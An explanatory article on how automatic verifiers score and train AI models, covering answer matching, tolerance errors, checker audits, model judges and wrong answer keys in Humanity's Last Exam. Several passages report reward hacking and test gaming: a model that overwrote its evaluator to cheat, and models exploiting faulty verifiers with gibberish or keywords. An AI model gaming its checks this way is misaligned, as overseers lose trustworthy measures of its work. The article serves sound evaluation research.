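# The limits of scoring AI models with automatic verifiers

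## What a verifier does and which tasks it can score

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what a model can do. One evaluation can produce thousands of responses, and expert graders are slow and expensive, so researchers usually leave the grading to software. A verifier is the program, model or procedure that turns a response into a verdict or a score. Some verifiers are a few lines of code that compare two numbers, while others run a test suite, check a formal proof step by step, or have a second language model grade the response. Most published figures for what models can do in mathematics and programming come from such software, so errors in a verifier carry over into those figures.

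### From prompt to score

Suppose a benchmark (a published evaluation that many groups run) contains this prompt: "A warehouse holds 125 crates with 80 tins in each. How many tins does it hold?" The model's response might work through the multiplication and end with "the warehouse holds 10,000 tins". The benchmark's answer key contains the reference answer, 10000. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a typical verifier as one that extracts a piece of the response, normalises it and compares it with the reference. Here the verifier extracts "10,000", deletes the comma and finds a match, so its verdict is a pass. If the model passes 430 of the benchmark's 500 questions, its score is 86%.

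Now suppose the extraction step keeps the full stop after the number, so the comparison fails. The verifier has rejected a correct response, which is called a false rejection (or false negative). Xin traced most failures of one widely used checker, in its default configuration, to whitespace and punctuation.

The opposite error is a false acceptance (or false positive), in which the verifier passes a wrong response. Another checker in the same audit accepts any number within 0.01% of the key, to allow for rounding, so it passes an answer of 10,001 when the key is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one it judged when the key was 10,000 or higher.

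That checker is deterministic, so it gives the same verdict every time for the same response. It is always wrong about 10,001, and running the evaluation again would never expose the fault. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from an audit of existing benchmarks' verifiers. In 35 of the 37 command-line tasks taken from one benchmark, the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes, an error that would recur on every run.

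### Five families of verifier

Answer comparison suits questions with a short answer. The strictest form requires the final answer to match the answer key character for character. Less strict programs parse both as mathematical expressions and test whether they are equivalent, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact matching for a set of encyclopaedia questions and an equivalence checker, Math-Verify, for mathematics.

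When the response is a program, the verifier can run it on test inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The program passes if every test succeeds. To score a repair to existing software, the verifier applies the model's change to the project and runs the project's tests. Benchmark authors usually hide the scoring tests from the model, because a model that could read them might write code that works only on those cases.

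Proof checking requires a language such as Lean, in which a mathematician can write a claim (the formal statement) and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check each step. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) accepts a proof only if it compiles, uses permitted axioms and leaves the formal statement unchanged. Under those rules, its system proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formalised problems from an American undergraduate competition.

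For an agent, meaning a model that takes actions in an environment, the verifier can check the environment's final state. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) builds copies of websites and pairs each task with a short program that tests the final state and returns pass or fail. One task is to sort a list of apartments by price and report the name and price of the first. *MultiVerse* (2026) compares the agent's changes to a database with those of a reference solution, but uses a language model for part of the comparison so that valid alternatives can pass.

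The remaining family of verifiers relies on judgment by a person or a model. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers rate responses to tasks from their own line of work on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. That is too expensive for most evaluations, so they use a model judge, a language model that reads the prompt and the response, often with a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns a grade. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, call their judge deterministic because they run it at temperature 0, the setting that removes random choice between words. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* more carefully describes a similar judge, run on fixed hardware and software, as almost deterministic. The setting affects only how repeatable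 the grades are, so Kelly and colleagues had to audit their judge's verdicts separately to learn whether they were right. They audited only the responses it had failed, so the audit could find false rejections but not false acceptances.

### When a deterministic check is reliable

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two requirements for testing an ability. A model should succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability, and the verifier should pass the model if and only if it succeeds.

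**The prompt fully specifies the task.** The warehouse question meets this condition, but "How many tins could the warehouse hold?" does not, because the answer depends on the shelving. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks by whether the prompt determines the right answer. In arithmetic, formal proof and code with a complete specification, it does. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have a determinate answer once someone supplies the missing context, such as another test result. For creative writing and open-ended advice, no amount of context would determine the answer. Majumdar calls the first group "fully verifiable", which slightly overstates the case, because a prompt can determine the right answer even when nobody has an easy way to recognise it.

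**The verifier recognises every acceptable response.** This is easy when the answer is a single integer and hard when there are many ways to do the task. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write verifiers for agent tasks, then tested them on solutions the models had not seen. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In one banking task, the verifier's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless read-only query, and it rejected all nine valid solutions. Human authors may well do better, but they face the same temptation to encode their own solution. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating verifiers, instructs them to test only behaviour that the task description requires. That does not help if the verifier cannot detect that two outputs are equivalent. An audit in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal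 Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) found six false rejections, and in all six the response described the right geometric surface with a different mesh of polygons.

A verifier should test the property that the evaluation is meant to measure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that a model can reach a correct answer through two errors that cancel out. Accepting that answer is correct if the evaluation measures final answers, but it is a false acceptance if the evaluation measures sound reasoning. The survey also describes a logic benchmark meant to test whether models could infer a general rule from examples. Its checker looked only at the labels that the rule assigned. Some models listed the labels one by one instead of giving a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

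**The model cannot alter the check.** An agent with access to the files may be able to edit the tests or read the answers. Gupta and Joshi report a training experiment in which a model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up cheating on 99.9% of attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. To guard against cheating, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keeps its research agent away from the test data, has a separate agent compute the score with standard code, and has another inspect the record for cheating.

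### Why checking is often easier than solving

A verifier can check a finished sudoku grid by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once and that the printed clues are unchanged. It doesn't have to try candidates and back out of dead ends, as a solver does. The check needs no answer key and works for a grid from any source.

Other tasks are no easier to check than to do until somebody prepares a way to check them. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. An answer key makes the check trivial because somebody has already done the work. Test suites do the same for code. Mathematics and programming look naturally checkable in large part because of this preparation, and a check is only as reliable as the answer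 key or test suite it uses.

An essay can be harder to check than to write. A writer can put down thirty factual claims in an hour, but a checker has to find a source for each and then decide whether the argument follows. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to a dartboard, which is easier to hit when it is bigger, though its exact edge is still hard to draw. The writer needs to produce only one acceptable essay, while the verifier has to distinguish acceptable essays from unacceptable ones. With a business plan, a program can add up the budget instantly, but finding out whether customers will pay takes years, and a single success or failure may owe a good deal to luck. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes a similar difficulty with security, since code written in an afternoon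 may need a full audit before anyone can call it safe.

The advantage partly persists when a language model does the checking without an answer key. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and estimated how much accuracy would rise if one model kept generating answers until another approved one. Mathematical and logical tasks gained most. Models that checked their own answers gained little on any task. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), however, models working on difficult open-ended mathematics judged their own steps correctly more often than they produced correct steps. This is a low bar, because a checker that approved every step would be right as often as the steps were correct.

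### The same verifiers in training

Developers also use verifiers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several responses to a prompt, the verifier's verdict on each response serves as its reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. A fault in the verifier can therefore distort both what the model learns and how it is later scored. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but a false acceptance that the model can reliably trigger may ruin it. In one experiment, the verifier wrongly rewarded responses for containing the word "python". The resulting model solved 0.6% of its arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean verifier, yet the faulty verifier would have given it a high score.

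### Will AI master whatever can be checked?

Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". In the ideal task, everyone agrees on how good a solution is, and the check takes seconds, runs on many responses at once, tracks real quality closely and can rank good solutions above mediocre ones. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes much the same argument in *Verifiability*. He asks whether a model can practise the task by starting afresh, making many attempts and getting an automatic reward for each.

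The best support comes from software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) tentatively estimated that by March 2026 public models could succeed about half the time on programming tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. These tasks were around 20 times as long as those the models could manage on a standard set of software tasks. Easy checking helps in training, and it also helps during the work itself because the model can write tests and keep fixing what fails. The models' taste and judgment were improving much more slowly. The estimate relies on a few demonstrations, but the roughly 20-fold difference is too large to be noise.

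Wei's own evidence is weaker because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. He points out that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but also that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular.

Models have also improved at open-ended work where researchers have measured it. Workers in the study by Mertens and colleagues accepted about 60% of leading models' responses on 1.5-hour tasks in mid-2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's coding agent succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model judged the results. Models also don't necessarily master a task just because its answers are easy to check. Kelly and colleagues collected simple questions with definite answers, such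 as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to answer four variants of a question correctly four times each.

So the law is fairly accurate about which abilities improve fastest, but it is a poor guide to what models cannot do.

### What a program can check, task by task

Most tasks have some part that a program can check, but automatic checks apply less widely than their success in mathematics and code might suggest. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* lists healthcare, law, engineering and business among the fields to which rule-based checks do not naturally extend. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the reach of such checks "surprisingly narrow even in structured domains".

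| Task | What a program can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with an integer answer | The final number matches the key | Whether the reasoning is sound; whether the key is right |
| Formal proof | The proof establishes the formal statement from permitted axioms | Whether the statement means what its author intended |
| Sudoku | Every rule and every printed clue | Nothing that matters to the puzzle |
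| Short factual question | The answer matches a stored answer or a listed variant | Right answers missing from the list; a key that is out of date |
| Software repair | The change passes the hidden tests | Behaviour without a test; most security flaws; whether others can maintain the code |
| Booking or banking task for an agent | The final records in the database | Whether a free-form report to the customer is clear and honest |
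| Scientific computation | The output lies within a tolerance of the reference | Whether a small difference is rounding or a mistake |
| Machine-learning research with a fixed metric | The score on hidden test data | Whether the explanation is right; whether the question was worth asking |
| Essay | Length, format, whether cited links exist | Whether all its claims are true; whether it persuades |
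| Business plan | The arithmetic in the budget | Whether the business would succeed |
| Medical advice | Doses against a reference table; known drug interactions | Whether the advice suits this patient, whose history may be incomplete |

A task can move between the columns. The forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a task that required models to reproduce an experiment. If each attempt is graded only pass or fail, almost all fail until GPT-5, and the ability seems to appear suddenly. Counting how many of 14 requirements each attempt met shows steady improvement from GPT-3.5 onward. The post argues that the task would have looked unsuited to automatic scoring in 2023, because attempts were then so poor that a verifier would have found almost no difference between them.

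## Comparing a short answer with an answer key

Extracting an answer, normalising it and comparing it with the key can each go wrong, however well the model solved the problem.

### From a response to a verdict

Many mathematics benchmarks require the model to put its final answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, the markup language mathematicians use to type formulas. The verifier extracts the contents of the last box. If there is no box, it may search for a phrase such as "the answer is" or take the last number in the response. Taking the last number is risky because the answer may come earlier. If a response ends "so Ann has 12 apples, which is 3 more than Tom", the verifier extracts 3 instead of 12. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that answer extraction alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

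Normalisation removes differences that shouldn't affect the verdict. The program deletes spaces, thousands separators and the dollar signs around LaTeX formulas, and it replaces alternative commands for the same symbol with one command. It can also delete too much. A rule that strips every comma turns the point (1,2) into (12), and a rule that strips units makes 5 metres equal to 5 centimetres.

The comparison often runs in stages, from strict to lenient. The program first compares the two answers as strings of characters. If they differ, it tries to read both as numbers and checks whether they are close enough. If that fails too, it parses both as symbolic expressions and uses a computer algebra system to check whether their difference simplifies to zero, as it does for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. No algorithm can decide equality for every pair of expressions, so the checker also needs a time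 limit. A response passes as soon as one stage accepts it, so each added stage can accept right answers that earlier stages missed but can also let wrong ones through.

Here is how the three comparisons treat some simple pairs when normalisation has not already resolved them:

| Key | Response | As strings | As numbers within 0.01% | As symbolic expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | No match | Match, if the program evaluates the fraction | Match |
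| 1/2 | 1/2. (with a full stop) | No match | The parser may fail on the full stop | The parser may fail on the full stop |
| {1, 2} | {2, 1} | No match | Does not apply | Match only if the parser recognises sets |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | No match | No match, because 3 is far from 180 | Match only if the program converts units |
| π | 3.1416 | No match | Match | No match |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | No match | Match | No match |

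Sets are hard to compare because LaTeX uses curly brackets for grouping as well as for sets, and a program that reads {2, 1} as a list will treat it as different from {1, 2}. Intervals are even harder because (0, 1) can mean a point in the plane or all the numbers between 0 and 1, and a program can't tell which without the question.

### Working through a tolerance

The checker in Xin's audit that passes 10,001 for 10,000 uses a relative tolerance of 0.0001. It accepts a response when

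|response − key| ÷ |key| ≤ 0.0001.

A relative tolerance of 0.0001 is too loose for counting problems and too tight for a question whose author expects a rounded constant. If the key is 10,000, a response of 10,001 passes because its relative error is exactly 0.0001. If the key is 9,999, a response of 10,000 fails because its relative error is slightly larger. With a key of 1,000,000, every whole number from 999,900 to 1,000,100 passes. The same rule rejects 3.14 as a value for π, because 3.14 is off by about 0.05% and the rule allows only 0.01%.

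An average error rate doesn't show that this checker's mistakes depend on the size of the key. The checker wrongly accepted 16.0% of the 1,287 off-by-one answers it judged, which is the share of keys that were 10,000 or larger. It would have accepted none in a test set whose keys were all below 10,000. The other three checkers in the audit rejected every off-by-one answer. The obvious fix is to compare whole-number answers exactly and to store a tolerance with each question that needs one.

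### An audit of four checkers

Xin's method needs no human graders. Xin takes an answer known to be right and rewrites it without changing its meaning, for example by adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. The rewritten answer must still be right, so any rejection is false. To find false acceptances, Xin changes the answer's meaning instead, as in the off-by-one test. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic because real datasets contain very few sets and intervals. Four checkers, two of them configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, produced 307,420 verdicts in all.

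Each checker's acceptance rate covers only the forms of answer that it claims to handle:

| Checker | Right rewrites accepted | Right rewrites that got any verdict | Share of failures due to whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 100% | 50.3% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | 93.0% |
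| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | 74.1% |

According to an earlier published figure, one evaluation harness accepts about 94% of its own reference answers, and the remaining failures were attributed to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin's breakdown suggests that much of the problem is simply punctuation or whitespace after the answer. Both Math-Verify settings accept one half written as a LaTeX fraction but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. A line of code that trims the answer before comparing it would prevent most such failures.

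The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite that it managed to judge, but it crashed or ran past its five-second limit on about one in eight correct rewrites. If the harness counts a missing verdict as a fail, the model loses the mark just as it would after a false rejection. If an auditor ignores missing verdicts, a checker that crashes on every answer that is a set will appear to make no mistakes with sets.

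The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. By the audit's counts, roughly half of these disagreements came from forms that the plain-expression setting is not meant to handle. Even so, two research groups could both report using Math-Verify and have scored the same responses very differently. The string normaliser and the cascade disagreed on only 0.4% of the rewrites that both judged.

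The ranking in the table is less reliable than the range of acceptance rates. When Xin left out the synthetic answers, acceptance ran from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the string normaliser fell to 87.8%, just behind the cascade. Xin describes the order as unchanged, but the top two swap places. The audit also doesn't measure how many points a real model would lose, because models don't produce these rewrites in equal numbers. For instance, a full stop after a boxed answer never reaches the comparison if the extraction step works.

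Rule-based scorers can mark many correct answers wrong when they are used on real responses. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, scored two small models with two popular evaluation harnesses. On a test of reading text in images, one harness gave the smaller model 82.2 out of 100 and the other gave it 25.6, although both gave it the same instructions. On a test of recognising objects in pictures, the larger model's score in one harness fell from 88.4 to 0.0 when a general instruction replaced the benchmark's own, which prescribes the form of the answer. The model was still almost as good at the task, since a small language model trained to compare answers with keys scored it at 88.4 with the benchmark's instruction and 87.1 with the general one. The rule-based scorer could recognise only answers in a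 particular form.

### How many right answers fail in practice

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error on ordinary responses. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 responses from several models and had GPT-4o label each response by comparing it with the key. Two people relabelled a sample and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The researchers then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong reasoning model. They report precision, the share of accepted responses that are right, and recall, the share of right responses that the checker accepts.

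Precision was about 99% or higher for every checker on every mathematics dataset, but recall was between 78% and 95%. Nearly every answer these checkers pass is therefore right, but a fail is much less informative because they also reject many right answers. In one case, a checker failed the answer n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 because the key wrote the same quantity, the number of ways to choose 4 corners from n, as a binomial coefficient. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result on a 500-problem subset of MATH, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

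The three rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics. On a dataset that includes physics and finance, their recalls were 35%, 47% and 58%, though their precision stayed at 98% or above. A model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would score about 38% under the checker with 47% recall.

Huang and colleagues also found that recall falls as the tested model gets stronger. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be longer and to have more equivalent forms. The verifier's errors therefore shrink a stronger model's measured lead over a weaker one.

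Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a rule-based checker rejects correct answers to mathematics problems. They had a model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. The checker rejected 226,000 responses that gave an answer in the required format, and two language models separately re-examined each of these. Both judged 87,000 of them to be right, and when the researchers checked 200 of those by hand, they disagreed with only one. The 87,000 were 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses, but less than 9% of all the responses, which numbered more than a million. On the problems from a collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejections were wrong.

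The most common cause was ordinary language in the key or the response. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as when one gives an interval and the other an inequality. Xu and colleagues point out that dataset builders often leave out problems whose answers are hard to check against a key. This makes the verifier reliable on the resulting benchmark but skews the selection of mathematics it covers.

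A verifier's accuracy depends heavily on the type of answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers on 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response labelled by people. Math-Verify judged 83.6% of numerical answers correctly, 72.0% of expressions, 19.4% of multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of free-form strings. A program that rejected every response would have scored 50%, so false rejections alone can't explain the last two figures. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted a missing verdict as an error.

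*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) reports 67.0% overall for Math-Verify on the same benchmark, while Yan and colleagues report 45.9%. On a harder version, the two figures are 76.0% and 32.5%. Configuration and the treatment of missing verdicts evidently affect studies of verifiers as much as they affect the benchmarks.

### Letting a model recheck the rejections

A rule-based checker is almost always right when it accepts an answer but often wrong when it rejects one, so a natural remedy is to recheck only the rejections. In this hybrid design, the rule-based checker runs first, and its acceptances are final. If it rejects a response, a language model compares the answer with the key and can overturn the rejection.

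Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify, a rule-based verifier, with a small reasoning model. Recall rose by about three percentage points on each of the four mathematics datasets. Precision barely changed on three of them but fell from 98.8% to 95.4% on the hardest. A model trained with the combined verifier as its reward averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0% with Math-Verify alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

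Xu and colleagues reduced the extra computation to 6%. Their rechecking model has 1.5 billion parameters and returns only "True" or "False". They also tried a version that reasons before it answers, but it was too slow to be practical in training. On a set of 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, a model trained with both the rules and the rechecking model scored 68.7%, compared with 58.6% for one trained with the rules alone. On more common benchmarks, the differences were small and sometimes favored the rules alone.

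The cost of checking answers with a language model is seldom an obstacle for an evaluation, which needs far fewer comparisons than training. Lee and colleagues put the cost of checking all 129,626 responses at $49 with GPT-5.4-mini and $324 with the larger GPT-5.5. Rechecking only the rejected responses would cost less. But on a test set that favoured disputed cases, the smaller model gave the right verdict 82.8% of the time and the larger one 90.2%, so some of the answers accepted on a recheck will be wrong.

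The greater drawback is a loss of protection against false acceptances, because a recheck can only turn a fail into a pass. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small verifier, and it became more accurate on a fixed set of responses. But when it was used to train another model, after about 450 steps that model was earning rewards for a single opening bracket or a stretch of gibberish. In separate tests, one small mathematics model accepted wrong answers accompanied by an explanation 77.9% of the time. Verifiers that return a verdict without writing out any reasoning had much lower failure rates, about 1% or less on the main attacks. Evaluation is less vulnerable than training because the tested model gets no feedback from the verifier, but the verifier can still accept a garbled answer.

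Zhao and colleagues use rules that return "correct", "incorrect" or no decision, and send only the undecided cases to a language model. A language model also drafts the rules from patterns in past errors, and a new rule is added only if it causes no new mistakes on 5,000 stored examples. The finished rules decided 32% of cases on four benchmarks and never contradicted the human labels. Adding them raised average accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1%. The gain is modest, but the rules are readable code, so a benchmark maker can see why an answer failed and change the rule.

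Models have quickly become better at checking answers. On the harder set from Yan and colleagues, the best model in 2025 scored 72.6%, barely above the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting every response. GPT-5.4-mini, far from the strongest model of 2026, scores about 90% with the same prompt. Most of the remaining disagreements come from faulty labels or ambiguity, which a better verifier will not fix. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 cases in which their system still disagreed with the labels, and attributed 53 to these causes and 27 to the verifier.

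### Several right answers

Suppose a question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30, and the key says 23. A rule-based checker will by default mark 29 wrong, although it is also correct. A model judge may accept 29 if it is given the question and works out the problem, but it may well reject 29 if it is told to compare the answer with the key.

When a question has only a few right answers, the benchmark maker can list them all. Factual questions also need such a list, since people and places go by several names. The maker can also reword a question so that it has only one right answer, for example by asking for the largest prime that meets a condition instead of any prime that does. Rewording takes little work and is reliable, though it changes the task slightly.

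An answer key can't list every correct answer when there are infinitely many. For example, if a question asks for two positive whole numbers whose squares add up to a perfect square, 3 and 4 are correct, and so are 5 and 12. For questions like this, the verifier should test whether the answer has the required property instead of matching it to a key. In this example, it would square the two numbers, add them and check whether the total is a perfect square.

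*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 olympiad problems that call for an explicit construction. One problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. The answer is 2,112. A model could guess that number or derive it from a faulty argument. If the model has to give the tile positions for a 25 × 25 grid, a program can check that the tiles don't overlap, that each row and column has exactly one bare square, and that there are at most 32 tiles, the minimum for that grid. Any valid layout passes, including one that the benchmark's creators hadn't thought of.

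Each of the 50 problems needs its own program, and a mistake in that program is as bad as a mistake in an answer key. Zhang and colleagues run every program on a known solution before they accept it, and people review whether it is too strict or too lax. Testing a construction also checks only part of the problem. A layout with 32 tiles shows that 32 is enough but not that 31 is too few, so the benchmark relies on a model judge with a rubric for the second claim.

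### An unstated convention

Whether two answers are equivalent often depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. The decimal version is wrong if the question requires an exact value, but fine if an engineer needs to know how much cable to buy. In another of their examples, a question asks for a torque in newton metres, the key is "6.79Nm" and the model answers "6.79". The answer should be marked correct because the question specifies the unit. If it didn't, the number alone would be incomplete.

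Rule-based checkers settle such cases by built-in conventions. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify's default setting accepted every answer in scientific notation and every answer with an added percent sign, while its plain-expression setting and the string normaliser accepted none. Xin doesn't count these as errors, since each program behaved as designed. The default setting also accepted every unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 for 1/3. That is usually right, but it is a false acceptance if the question required the simplest form, which the checker can't detect because it does not use the question.

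A model judge that reads the question can infer the convention, which is a large part of its advantage. In a problem about an acute angle, the small reasoning model that Huang and colleagues used converted 45° to π/4 radians and correctly accepted an answer that the rules had rejected. But this inference is a guess, so two judges may infer different conventions.

The better remedy is to state the convention. A prompt can include "give your answer in metres, to two decimal places", and the benchmark maker can store the permitted units and tolerance with the key. This also has a drawback, because the score then depends partly on whether the model follows formatting instructions. If the benchmark isn't meant to test that, the checker should accept any clear answer, and the prompt should only remove the ambiguity. Xin recommends that anyone publishing a score also publish the verifier's name,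 version and settings, which at least lets others see which conventions applied. Vague task descriptions cause the same problem in coding benchmarks, where hidden tests may check for a detail that the description never mentioned.

### A wrong key

If the answer key is wrong, even a verifier that compares answers perfectly will fail every model that answers correctly and pass any model that makes the same mistake as the key's author. Having a model recheck the rejected answers doesn't help much, because it usually judges them against the same key. The problem also occurs in well-known datasets. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions about turning text into database queries.

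The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues released in a 2025 paper of the same name on behalf of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own literature-searching agent and outside experts. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse released the questions that held up as a separate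 vetted set.

The way the benchmark was built helps explain such a high rate. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer. Ríos also points to the selection rule, which kept only questions that leading models failed. This kind of filter increases the share of wrong keys. If contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can correctly answer 80% of the other 950, the filter removes 760 good questions and keeps 190. It keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. The filter alone has raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 21%.

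The prize money may have made matters worse by rewarding trick questions. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which laboratories have made only a few atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. A chemist could reasonably object that it was not part of the Earth's matter in any useful sense, or that it might not be a gas.

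By September 2025, the maintainers had responded with a revised paper and their own check of a subset centred on health and the life sciences. They found that experts disagreed with the key on 18% of questions. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the rule for deciding when an answer counts as disputed. Even 18% is high for a benchmark on which a few points may separate the leading models.

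In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and its answer separately, and the team ran several leading models eight times on each item to see where they disagreed with the key. A further panel then decided which items to accept, and passed 668 of the 2,500 unchanged. For items that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a final reviewer chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 went into an "uncertain" set, each with a note on why it was unresolved and the expertise needed to settle it.

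The share of original answers that were wrong is lower than 73%, because the reviewers admitted an item to the verified set only if nobody saw a serious risk of ambiguity, and some of the faults on their list concern wording or notation. The effect on scores allows a better estimate. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other items hardly moved, these items made up about a quarter of the total, in line with the earlier audits.

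Using models to help correct a test for models is somewhat circular. Experts are more likely to recheck an answer when several models agree on it, and if they defer to that agreement, the new key will favour the models. People made the final decisions, but this bias may still account for some of the gain. Questions where confident models disagree with the key are nevertheless good candidates for review. Zhai and colleagues found that a model's confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or the key.

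The original version of Humanity's Last Exam was still widely used in 2026, so scores need to be labeled with the version used. Wrong answer keys in the original also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If 18% of the keys in a subject are wrong, a model that knows the subject perfectly will score about 82%, and a model that scores much higher has probably seen the keys or learned the same errors.

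Other benchmark makers can do the expensive human review earlier. Yan and colleagues had at least two people label every response in their test of verifiers and brought in a third when the first two disagreed. Reviewers of expert questions need time and access to the literature, and they should have no stake in the original answer. When an answer key changes, the benchmark should get a new version number because old and new scores are no longer comparable.

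### A question with no answer

When a question leaves out information needed to answer it, scoring against an answer key by default rewards guessing what the question's writer meant. For example, a question might ask for the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 centimetres, which could be anything up to 25 square centimetres. If the writer was thinking of a square and put 25 in the key, the verifier will pass a model that guesses the same and fail one that points out that the question can't be answered.

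Zhai and colleagues note that a question can be invalid because it leaves out a necessary condition, contradicts itself, rests on a false statement or assumes a theory that later work has overturned. Puzzle sets can also contain impossible instances, as happened with some river-crossing puzzles. Such defects are hard to spot from the scores, because models score low on both impossible questions and very hard ones.

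If a missing condition caused the problem, the maker can add it, for example by changing "rectangle" to "square". If experts can't agree on an answer, or an answer would depend on unusual assumptions, it is safest to leave the item out of the score. Dropping items has its own risk, because the disputed questions are often the hardest, and a maker who drops them after seeing the results can unintentionally favour a particular model. Fixing the rule for dropping items in advance avoids that bias. Zhai and colleagues keep the dropped items in a separate set, which allows specialists to restore them later.

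A benchmark can also deliberately include unanswerable questions to test whether a model can identify them. The key should mark these questions as having no answer, and the instructions should make clear that this is an acceptable response. These responses are among the hardest short answers for a rule-based checker to score, because they can be phrased in many ways.

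## Scoring code by running tests

Programmers can solve the same problem in many ways, so coding benchmarks run a submitted program instead of comparing it with a stored solution. The best-known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task starts from an issue (a user's bug report or request) that the project's developers have since resolved.

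### How SWE-bench scores a change

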